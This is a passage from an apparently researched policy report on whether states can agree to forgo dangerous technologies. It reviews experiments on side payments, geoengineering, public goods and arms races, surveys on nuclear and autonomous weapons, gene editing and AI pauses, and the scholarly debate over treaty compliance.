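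In theory, the teams have plenty of room for a deal. In a pair where one team wants 6 units and the other wants 10, the keener team loses 24 tokens if it stops at 6, and the other gains 40. Any payment between 24 and 40 tokens can therefore leave both better off. In a group of six, stopping at a total of 6 loses the two keenest teams 32 tokens each and gains the other four 40 each. Compensating the two keenest teams takes 64 tokens, which is more than any one of the other teams gains. Any two of them could pay it and still come out ahead, but each would prefer that two others did.

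Ghidoni and colleagues tested two sets of rules for payments between teams. Under the decentralised rules, any team could offer any other up to 150 tokens to produce a stated amount, or to stay above or below it. Under the structured rules, only teams that wanted less produced than the keenest did could make offers, of 34 or 70 tokens for a total of 2 or 6. In groups of six, the two keenest teams were paid only if each produced half the requested total, and they split the money equally. Under both sets of rules, payment was automatic once the recipient complied, so neither side could break the deal.

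| | No payments possible | Decentralised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total in groups of six | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Share of possible joint earnings in groups of six | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Rounds with a payment, pairs | – | 29% | 48% |
| Rounds with a payment, groups of six | – | 68% | 28% |

Only the structured rules produced a statistically significant fall in the total. For pairs, theory predicts a payment in every round. For groups of six, it allows two outcomes, one with enough payments to bring the total down to 6 and one with no payments.

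The teams were interested in a deal. In groups of six, at least one team made an offer in 97% of rounds under the decentralised rules and 87% under the structured ones. The main problem was the quality of the offers, which is easiest to judge in pairs. Nearly nine in ten offers to the keener team would have benefited the sender, but only 28% of the decentralised offers would have left the recipient at least as well off as free driving did, compared with 79% of the structured ones. Recipients also turned down some offers that would have benefited both sides, accepting 6 out of 14 under the decentralised rules and 62 out of 77 under the structured ones.

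Larger groups also had the problem of combining their offers. Under the decentralised rules, when the two keenest teams received at least two offers between them, all the offers went to the same team in 36% of cases, leaving the other free to go on producing. Under the structured rules, a single offer of 34 tokens gave each of the keenest teams 17, about half of what it would lose by complying. In 59% of rounds, the keenest teams did not take up the offers they received.

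The chat messages within teams show little confusion about the rules, but about a third of the messages sent at the offer stage were about how useless offers were. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that the keenest teams may have felt entitled to their preferred level and wanted more than the predicted price to give it up, though the experiment could not test this. The structured rules seem to have worked better mainly because they offered fewer choices. A fixed menu of payments might also help governments if it included a price the keenest state would accept.

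### A risky technology that anyone can release

Some participants used a dangerous technology even when they had very little to gain from it. In Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, 104 people played in groups of four that shared 200 tokens. They stood to lose every token they kept, but each token a member contributed protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so a group that contributed 100 was completely safe. In some sessions, if a group contributed less than 100, any member could deploy a free technology for all four. If it worked, everyone kept all their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them all.

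The last column of this table adds a calculation of how often at least one of four people would deploy the technology if they decided independently.

| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Individuals who deployed it | At least one of four deploys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology | 78 | 8% | – | – |
| 90% | 65 | 8% | 79.5% | over 99% |
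| 50% | 93 | 36% | 15.3% | 49% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% | 3.1% | 12% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% | 6.8% | 25% |

If a group has contributed 90 tokens, each member can keep 90% of their remaining tokens for certain. Anyone who instead deploys a technology with a 10% chance of success creates a 90% chance that everybody is left with nothing. Participants still deployed it in 6 of 88 decisions at these odds, and in 3 of 96 when the chance of success was 30%. The numbers are small, and the choices could reflect carelessness, a taste for gambling or spite. But the calculation shows how the unilateralist's curse can turn a few odd choices into a substantial risk for the group.

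Contributions rose with the technology at all but the best odds, where they fell, though not significantly. In theory the technology should have reduced contributions or left them unchanged. At the lower odds, groups were also three to five times as likely to make themselves completely safe as they were without the technology. Cherry and colleagues suggest that people contributed more because they feared somebody would deploy it. Fear of a reckless actor can therefore strengthen cooperation when the others can remove that actor's opportunity. In the arms race game, the same fear has the opposite effect because the only protection is to arm.

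### Conditional cooperators and free riders

People who face the same payoffs also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. Economists usually study this with a public goods game. In a common version, four people receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. A token kept is worth 1 to its owner, while a token contributed is worth 0.4 to each of the four. Each token contributed raises the group's total earnings but costs the contributor 0.6, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing.

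Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked players how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. This method separates a person's willingness to cooperate from their guess about what the others will do. Half the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. According to FORRT's record of attempts to replicate the study, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix of other types.

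Conditional cooperators resemble the conditional restrainers in the stag hunt, except that here a player always earns more by giving nothing, so their cooperation must have a motive other than money, such as a sense of fairness. Some governments might therefore keep an agreement even when, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they would gain more by breaking it.

Mixed groups, however, have trouble staying cooperative. If a third of people are free riders, a randomly chosen group of four has a 20% chance of containing none, and a group of six has a 9% chance. Suppose one member of a group of four never gives anything, while the other three give all 20 tokens in the first round and then each match the average that the other members gave in the previous round. The three members' contributions fall by a third each round, to about 4 tokens each by the fifth.

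Cooperation can decline even without free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the usual decline in contributions to people who want to give somewhat less than others do. If all four members of a group give 20 tokens in the first round and then 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, each gives about 13 tokens in the fifth round and about 8 in the tenth. An agreement may therefore erode when every party complies a little less fully than it believes the others do, even if none intends to break it.

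One remedy is to put cooperative people together. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation among Like-Minded People* (2005), Gächter and Thöni had participants make an initial contribution, sorted them into groups by how much they gave, and told them how they had been grouped. Groups of cooperators kept contributions higher than even the most cooperative random groups. Groups of free riders also cooperated for a while, which they had a selfish reason to do while future rounds remained, but their cooperation eventually collapsed.

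Sorting is less useful for dangerous technologies. In the experiment, each group's contributions benefited only its own members, and free riders in other groups could not harm them. A coalition of cautious states, however, can still be harmed by what other states build. The result applies better to agreements whose benefits members can keep for themselves, such as a shared research programme or a trading bloc.

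Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl studied voluntary membership in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Players first decided whether to join an institution that would penalise any member who did not contribute in full. Those who joined then had to agree unanimously to set it up. In theory, an institution can be worth setting up for its members even if other players stay outside and benefit without contributing. Players often created institutions, which raised both contributions and earnings, but they were unwilling to create one when some of the group had stayed out. Reluctant states might likewise reject an agreement that would benefit them because they resent an outsider's free ride. This obstacle is different from the fear that the outsider will build the technology, and a side payment to the outsider could make the resentment worse.

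Punishment can also sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. A selfish player would never do this, but participants punished free riders heavily, and more so the further they fell below the group's usual contribution. The threat of punishment raised contributions almost to the maximum.

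Whether states could do the same depends on how much punishing others would hurt them. In the free-driving game, a team that wants 2 units can hurt a team that wants 10 by pushing the total above 10, but it loses 14 tokens for every 10 the other team loses. Punishing a free driver was therefore much less attractive there, and few teams seem to have tried. Sanctions against a state that builds a dangerous technology will be more credible if they hurt that state far more than they hurt the states imposing them.

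### Arming with nothing to gain

*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment that removed every material reason for aggression. It paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past lottery earnings, 90% of future ones and the ability to strike back. If both players had the same number, a strike ruined both.

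A strike brought the attacker no money, so players who cared only about their earnings, and knew that the other did too, would neither arm nor strike. The outcome was much worse:

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
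| The same, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

Among those who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% said they did so for security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. Their fear of being struck had some basis, because three players in the first version struck in the last round, when they no longer had anything to protect. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, arming spreads from a few states that gain by it. The experimental result goes further, because no player gained money by arming, yet both players bought a rocket at every opportunity in 12 of the 29 pairs in the first version.

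Visible differences in strength led to strikes. In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and the leader struck in 13 of them, nine times immediately. Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes but did not reduce spending. A treaty that reveals each side's arsenal without limiting it could also provoke a strike by showing one side that it has a temporary lead. However, players had no opportunity to agree on limits, so the experiment did not test inspection as part of a disarmament agreement.

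In the version with trade, players could also divide AU$7 in each round until one of them struck. They nearly always agreed, usually on equal shares, and strikes were much rarer. Like the shared discoveries in Stafford and Trager's pact, trade gave both players a continuing benefit that they would lose by attacking.

A later experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a rising power and a declining one that may prefer to fight while it is still strong. The rising side offered a bargain, and the declining side accepted it or fought. Wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit to future terms. Communication and repeated dealings also made wars less common.

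In Khan's test of the arms race game, fewer participants built than predicted. When they could not talk, 26 of 40 built in the version where everyone was predicted to, and 22 of 40 built in the other. When they could talk, only 3 of 40 built in each version. On average, about four in every 40 were unconditional developers, so talk may have restrained even some of them. Participants who expected their partner to build were much more likely to build themselves, as the model assumes.

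The two games differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Khan's participants chose only once, and a participant who was the only one to hold back still got 3 points out of a possible 16. In the game by Abbink and colleagues, a player who fell behind could lose almost everything at any time, and this risk lasted for 13 rounds.

### Students and governments

In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink notes that a laboratory lets researchers change one factor while keeping the others constant, but that its artificial setting may make the results a weaker guide to behavior outside it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. For example, random assignment gives good reason to believe that the structured rules caused the fall in production, but the share of rounds with a payment (28%) is not an estimate of how often governments would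 make a deal.

The students in Bologna played for small sums. They earned about €20 for a two-hour session, and a team that wanted 2 units would have gained only 20 cents a round if a group of six had cut its total from 10 to 6. Ghidoni and colleagues found no sign that participants made more good offers when the stakes were larger, but even then the largest possible gain from a deal was only about 40 cents before subtracting the payment. A government that expects a catastrophe would presumably make its offer more carefully, but it might also be much less willing to trust the recipient.

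Most participants were students with no experience of diplomacy. Governments have expert advisers, who might see that an offer is too low or that a strike gains nothing. But Abbink and colleagues point out that even rational players may depart far from the predicted peace if they slightly doubt each other's rationality. Governments also have fewer chances to learn. The students' mistakes in the counteraction game shrank over 15 rounds, but a state may be able to release a dangerous technology only once.

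Payments should be harder to arrange between governments than they were in the side-payment experiment. There, every team knew exactly how much production every other team wanted, so none could demand more money by exaggerating how much it wanted, and the computer enforced each deal. Governments can hide their preferences and break their promises.

The experiment was also harder than diplomacy because teams could not discuss their offers with one another. Ghidoni and colleagues note that participants in most similar bargaining experiments could talk freely and usually reached efficient deals. Diplomats can talk for years, and groups of countries can agree on a joint offer before they make it. The low rate of payments is therefore weak evidence that governments could not buy restraint, but it shows that a deal can fail even when both sides would gain, everyone's preferences are known and nobody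 can cheat.

The experiments also don't show how willing real governments are to develop dangerous technologies. Abatayo and colleagues gave a third of their teams the highest ideal level of cooling because that made a useful test, not because a third of countries want that much.

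## Surveys and stated positions: how far willingness differs

In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game, the outcome depends on how many governments are nearly willing to build. In the extended moratorium model, it depends on how bad the less worried state thinks a catastrophe would be. Governments don't answer surveys about either, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys of citizens and officials, and from votes and speeches, which show only what governments choose to say.

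### Nuclear weapons

For *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026) surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023, when Russia was making nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. Each sample matched its country's mix of ages and sexes. Some results cover only 20 or 23 of the countries.

| Question | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|
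| Supports the UN treaty that seeks to ban all nuclear weapons | 68% | 85% |
| Would approve if own government built nuclear weapons, or more of them | 13% | 85% |
| Strongly disagrees that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified | 25% | 70% |
| Approves of US nuclear use after a conventional attack on an ally | 30% | 67% |
| Approves of US nuclear use after a nuclear attack on an ally | 62% | 87% |

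Countries differ little over a ban that would apply to everyone, but widely over building weapons of their own. Approval of building them was highest in Egypt (85%), Saudi Arabia (79%), India (75%) and South Korea (69%). It was 48% in Poland, 36% in the United Kingdom, 34% in the United States, and between 13% and 31% in seven other countries, including Germany, Japan and Sweden.

At least 68% of Egyptians support the ban and 85% would approve of an Egyptian bomb, so at least 53% hold both views. Sukin and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people may want other countries to disarm but want weapons for their own, the preference that produces a prisoner's dilemma. Others may prefer a world without nuclear weapons but want their own country to have them if that is not achievable, as a conditional restrainer would. An agreement would be far easier to keep among the second group, but the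 survey cannot distinguish the two.

Experiments that describe a particular crisis give a better idea of why people are willing or unwilling. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about destroying a critical target and varied how much more effective a nuclear weapon would be than a conventional one. Willingness to use the nuclear weapon rose steeply with its military advantage. Those who still refused seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow by using nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

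According to a summary in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Sagan and Valentino later asked respondents to imagine a war that Iran had started and that had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could invade, which would probably kill 20,000 more Americans, or attack an Iranian city. Nearly 60% of respondents would have approved of a nuclear strike that killed two million people.

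Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) compared four countries in *Kettles of Hawks* and found Israelis the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, with the French and Americans about equal in between. In all four, a majority or near majority would use nuclear weapons if they worked better than the alternatives, and support fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose. The four publics seem to weigh the same things but have different thresholds for supporting nuclear use. This is roughly like Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which all states follow one rule but have different costs.

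All these experiments concern the use of weapons a country already has. Someone who would use a bomb in a desperate war might still prefer that nobody had built one.

### Autonomous weapons

The most recent comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the study in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses included analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

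The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country. Differences between countries were only moderate. Within countries, people who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to its military use. People who thought military force was often justified were also more favourable, but to a lesser extent. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for support for the fully autonomous system.

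Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them regard a dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. In the moratorium model, a state that sees more danger is more inclined to pause. The survey result gives some reason to doubt that fear of a technology always favours restraint, but only a weak one, because the questions about risk covered job losses and the manipulation of voters as well as loss of control and threats to humanity's existence.

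Older Ipsos surveys include Russia, India, Israel and South Korea, which are not among the nine countries but matter to any agreement on these weapons. In Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed using such weapons and 21% supported it. Opposition was strongest in Sweden, at 76%, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). In ten of the 28 countries, the sample was richer and better connected to the internet than the population as a whole.

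The wording may have raised opposition somewhat. According to Human Rights Watch, the question began with a statement that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of these weapons. A campaign for a ban also paid for the survey.

In the 2018 round of Ipsos's survey, which covered 26 countries, half of Indians and 41% of Israelis supported lethal autonomous weapons (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and South Korea, at 74%. It was 60% in China, 59% in Russia, 54% in the United Kingdom and 52% in the United States, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against these weapons.

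Government positions match these figures poorly. Fleck (2026) reports a count by the coalition's research team in which 127 countries supported a ban, 53 had no clear position and 12 opposed one. The opponents include India and Israel, where public support for the weapons was strongest, but also South Korea, where three-quarters of the public opposed them. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia also opposed a ban, but China is not among the opponents.

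Votes at the United Nations show a similar minority, though its membership shifts. In 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A broader resolution on military AI passed in 2025 by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Israel joined Russia in opposing it, while China and India neither opposed it nor abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The two texts differ, so the different votes do not necessarily mean that any government changed its mind. Both resolutions also asked for little more than discussion and reports,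 so governments could vote in favour without committing to much.

In November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a conference in Geneva. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, and Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Russia obstructed the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules.

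The convention works by consensus, so a single state could block the proposal. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The states that wanted a treaty could still make one outside the convention, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

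### Human enhancement and heritable gene editing

Attitudes to altering human beings vary widely even within one country. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, surveyed 5,556 Americans. Each read about one imaginary technology that would improve health, appearance or productivity. It used an implant, gene editing that affected only the user, or gene editing that the user's children could inherit. The researchers also varied the severity of the side effects and whether the technology restored a normal ability or enhanced it.

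About 53% of respondents said they would use the technology described to them. In the health and productivity versions, about 28% would refuse it however large the benefit. Calling the technology an enhancement raised this refusal by about 9 percentage points, while severe side effects raised it by only 3.5 points. Telling people that children could inherit the change barely affected refusal, but it did make them want stricter regulation.

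Only about 6% of respondents wanted a ban. The most popular choice, at 44%, was to keep the technology legal under strict control. Most of those who would never use it still did not want to forbid others from using it. An actor's willingness to forgo a technology is therefore a poor guide to whether it would support an agreement. Some governments might forgo heritable editing at home but see no reason to stop their neighbours, particularly if they think it harms only those who choose it.

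### What publics and governments say about AI

Polls in the United States show broad support for caution. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt, commissioned the poll, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. In 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction.

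These figures show a preference for everybody waiting, but not how many Americans would want their own country to wait while China went ahead, and the models depend on that number. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised this issue when it criticized the proposed halt, saying it would give China an enormous advantage if the United States acted alone.

In autumn 2026, the British, American and Chinese governments all spoke of keeping humans in control of AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged states to agree on this principle. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

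The American and Chinese governments gave different accounts of what their leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that month. President Trump said that he and President Xi saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

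Trump's remarks on AI varied over the autumn. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

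The early November remark is consistent with a government that would hold back if others did. The September remark suggests one that sees little danger. A foreign government judging American willingness by such statements could reach opposite conclusions within ten weeks. It would also have to consider that either remark might be a bargaining tactic.

None of these statements includes an offer to forgo any kind of AI. A government could promise human control and keep developing more capable systems as fast as before, so the shared language is weak evidence of a shared willingness to stop. A pledge to draft treaties like those Scher and colleagues propose would be much stronger evidence.

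Votes can be just as hard to interpret. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against the resolution. It also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, so these governments may have objected to that rather than to human control.

### Whether public attitudes move policy

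Historical records suggest that leaders pay attention to their citizens' views, so surveys can help show whether agreements can last. Schwartz (2024), in an article on public reactions to nuclear strikes, recounts that President Truman hesitated to use nuclear weapons in Korea partly because he feared how other states, especially allies, would react. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later warned that using them over Berlin "would surely cost us our allies".

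An experiment on officials gives more direct evidence. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) questioned 103 members of the British parliament and 826 government employees in policy roles, 406 of them British and 420 American. Participants imagined advising their leader after Iran had used chemical weapons on their country's troops. Some read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that 81% opposed it.

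| Share likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

The result for members of parliament fell just short of statistical significance, probably because so few took part. Public opinion made a smaller difference, 9 to 11 points, when the scenario was a North Korean nuclear attack. Smetana and colleagues note that similar experiments on conventional military action, with Israeli and British legislators and American officers, found effects of 15 to 19 points.

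The participants were answering a questionnaire, not deciding whether to kill people, and most were not senior. The experiment also showed them an unusually one-sided poll. But the effect is large enough that a shift in public opinion could plausibly make a reluctant adviser willing. Participants also thought India more likely to carry out a nuclear threat if the Indian public supported it, so public opinion in a country may affect how much rivals fear that country.

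Leaders respond to what they believe the public thinks, and those beliefs can be wrong. Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country carried out a nuclear strike. Support was no lower when an ally or partner struck than when the respondent's own country did, contrary to what Dulles expected and Schwartz had predicted. Support ranged from 37% to 54%, he reports in Lawfare. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. If publics are equally forgiving of allies that break an agreement, governments will find it harder to punish those allies.

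Publics and governments also have large and lasting differences over nuclear weapons. At least two-thirds of people in every country that Sukin and colleagues surveyed support the treaty banning them, but most of those countries have not signed it. In October 2026, China and Russia voted against a milder Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, while the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The public can also be more willing than its government to acquire nuclear weapons. Indonesia and Nigeria have ratified the treaty, yet 62% of Indonesians and 56% of Nigerians would approve if their governments built nuclear weapons. A future leader in either country who wanted to leave the treaty might meet less resistance than ratification suggests.

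Leaders also influence public opinion. Sukin and colleagues point out that people in Finland and Sweden strongly favoured disarmament, but after Russia's nuclear threats their leaders persuaded them to join NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear weapons. A match between opinion and policy alone therefore does not show which caused the other.

Developers of a technology can differ from both. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Roussel and colleagues recount, and all three companies kept developing AI. In 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. These examples fit Jones's suspicion that the people who build AI tolerate more risk than the average person, though the executives may also believe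 that a rival would develop it less safely.

Developers are not always the more willing side. Jungherr and colleagues mention a public dispute in which Anthropic tried to restrict military uses of its AI and the Pentagon resisted.

### Why moral refusals weaken

In a UMass Amherst survey, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Yet nearly 60% approved of such a strike in Sagan and Valentino's hypothetical scenario involving Iran. The samples and questions differ, but the gap is probably mainly due to the UMass question being abstract, with no mention of any harm from refusing to strike.

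*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) measures how refusal to use nuclear weapons changes as the projected American losses from refusing rise. It reports separate surveys of about 200 Americans each, which offered a choice between a nuclear strike on Iran and continuing a ground war with projected American losses of between zero and 40,000. When the strike would kill two million civilians, the share preferring it rose from 15% with no losses mentioned to 36% at the highest figure. The share strongly preferring the ground war fell from 51% to 25%.

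A rival's action has an even larger effect. Only 6% of Britons think it acceptable for their country to use nuclear weapons first, but 55% would support a counterattack after a nuclear strike on the United Kingdom, according to YouGov's *The nuclear dilemma*. In a March 2024 YouGov poll in the United States, the figures were 17% and 62%.

These shifts may occur partly because some people who call an act wrong object mainly to its consequences. Anyone who refuses to use nuclear weapons for fear of setting a precedent, as many did in the study by Press and colleagues, loses that reason once an enemy has used them. Other people hold moral views that favour violence in some circumstances. Schwartz draws on a psychological theory in which people see violence as virtuous when it protects their own group, so a threat to compatriots creates a duty to act that competes with the duty not to kill. Singer's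 doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), finds a related pattern for technology, with people becoming more willing to bear economic costs when they faced competition from an adversary.

Some people would keep refusing under pressure. After a nuclear attack on their own country, 22% of Britons and 19% of Americans would still oppose a nuclear response. The 28% of Americans who rejected human enhancement whatever its benefit also seem to have a fixed moral limit. But nobody asked them to consider a rival's conduct, such as a neighbouring country's enhanced workers taking their jobs, and their refusal might be less firm if someone did.

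The models can account for some of these findings. A conditional restrainer has fixed preferences but changes its choice when it expects a rival to build, and many supporters of a counterattack may be reasoning this way. Other findings are harder to explain with the models. Officials changed their advice after reading a poll that contained no new information about Iran, and respondents judged the same improvement differently when the researchers described it as an enhancement. These responses are closer to changes in willingness itself.

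A government that signs an agreement with a reluctant partner cannot assume that the partner will stay reluctant. A war, a rival's breach or a persuasive leader could make it willing, and several countries might change together if they all feared the same event. Measurements taken in a quiet year probably understate how willing states would be in a crisis. Willingness can also fall, as in studies cited by Smetana and colleagues in which support for nuclear strikes dropped after people read vivid descriptions of the aftermath or reminders of the laws against targeting civilians.

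## Statistical studies of who joins treaties and who keeps them

Most governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. This seems like only limited evidence that agreements to forgo dangerous technologies would work, because governments choose which treaties to sign, and those most willing to develop a technology may stay outside or insist on weak terms.

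### The dispute over compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that statistics cannot prove this, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is reasonable, because busy officials follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages every time. States also spend years shaping a treaty to suit them and need not sign it if it doesn't, and most officials feel some duty to obey the law. When the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence in space, it had a special legal unit check each test against the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. However, the unit's rules were secret, and the United States would probably not have accepted similar assurances from the Soviet Union.

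Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that large changes take. Of the many arms control violations that the United States accused the Soviet Union of, they consider only one beyond reasonable dispute. The 1972 treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to remove the radar. The United States also tested the limits, by putting shelters over its missile silos despite a promise not to obstruct satellite surveillance. Chayes and Chayes compare the tolerance of such breaches to that of American highway police, who seldom stop drivers for going slightly over the speed limit.

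Some of this reasoning applies poorly to bans on technology. A government can rarely blame its own breach on a lack of capacity, because any state can refrain from testing bombs in the atmosphere. Capacity matters more when the treaty requires a government to control private companies. Iraq, for instance, bought equipment for its nuclear programme from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls. Tolerating breaches is also riskier when a single small one could cause a catastrophe.

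Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but attribute it to states choosing treaties they expect to find easy. They compare this to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts no more wrong notes at concerts than before, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. They therefore judge a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

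Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because countries gain more by cheating on them. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country responds to cheating by raising its tariffs for two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Since a country must lose at least as much from the penalty as it gains by cheating, a penalty that deters a country reluctant to develop a technology may be too weak to deter a country keen to develop it.

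The main arms treaties of the Cold War were mostly shallow. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Treaties also banned certain weapons from outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, but Downs and colleagues point out that neither superpower had a cost-effective plan to put major weapons there.

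Two later treaties required much deeper cuts but had no enforcement provisions. The 1987 INF treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and the 1991 START agreement cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as counterexamples, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. This explanation fits START better than the INF treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. But Gorbachev's government may by then have been much less willing to compete than earlier Soviet governments.

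The naval limits agreed in Washington in 1922 were ambitious, and several countries broke them. Japan and Italy built cruisers 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. These breaches had little to do with ambiguity or a lack of capacity.

The two sides agree that states sign treaties that suit them, but disagree about how to get states to accept more demanding ones. Chayes and Chayes suggest starting with modest obligations and adding to them as experience grows. States did this to protect the ozone layer. A 1985 convention required only cooperation, a 1987 protocol halved the use of certain harmful chemicals, and a 1990 amendment phased them out. Downs and colleagues reply that international trade rules became stricter only as enforcement became stronger. But they concede that new technologies, changing prices, new ideas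 and domestic political change have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. An agreement to forgo a technology could therefore become more demanding without much enforcement if the parties became less willing to develop it. However, negotiators know much less about how to reduce that willingness than about how to design penalties.

### The selection effect

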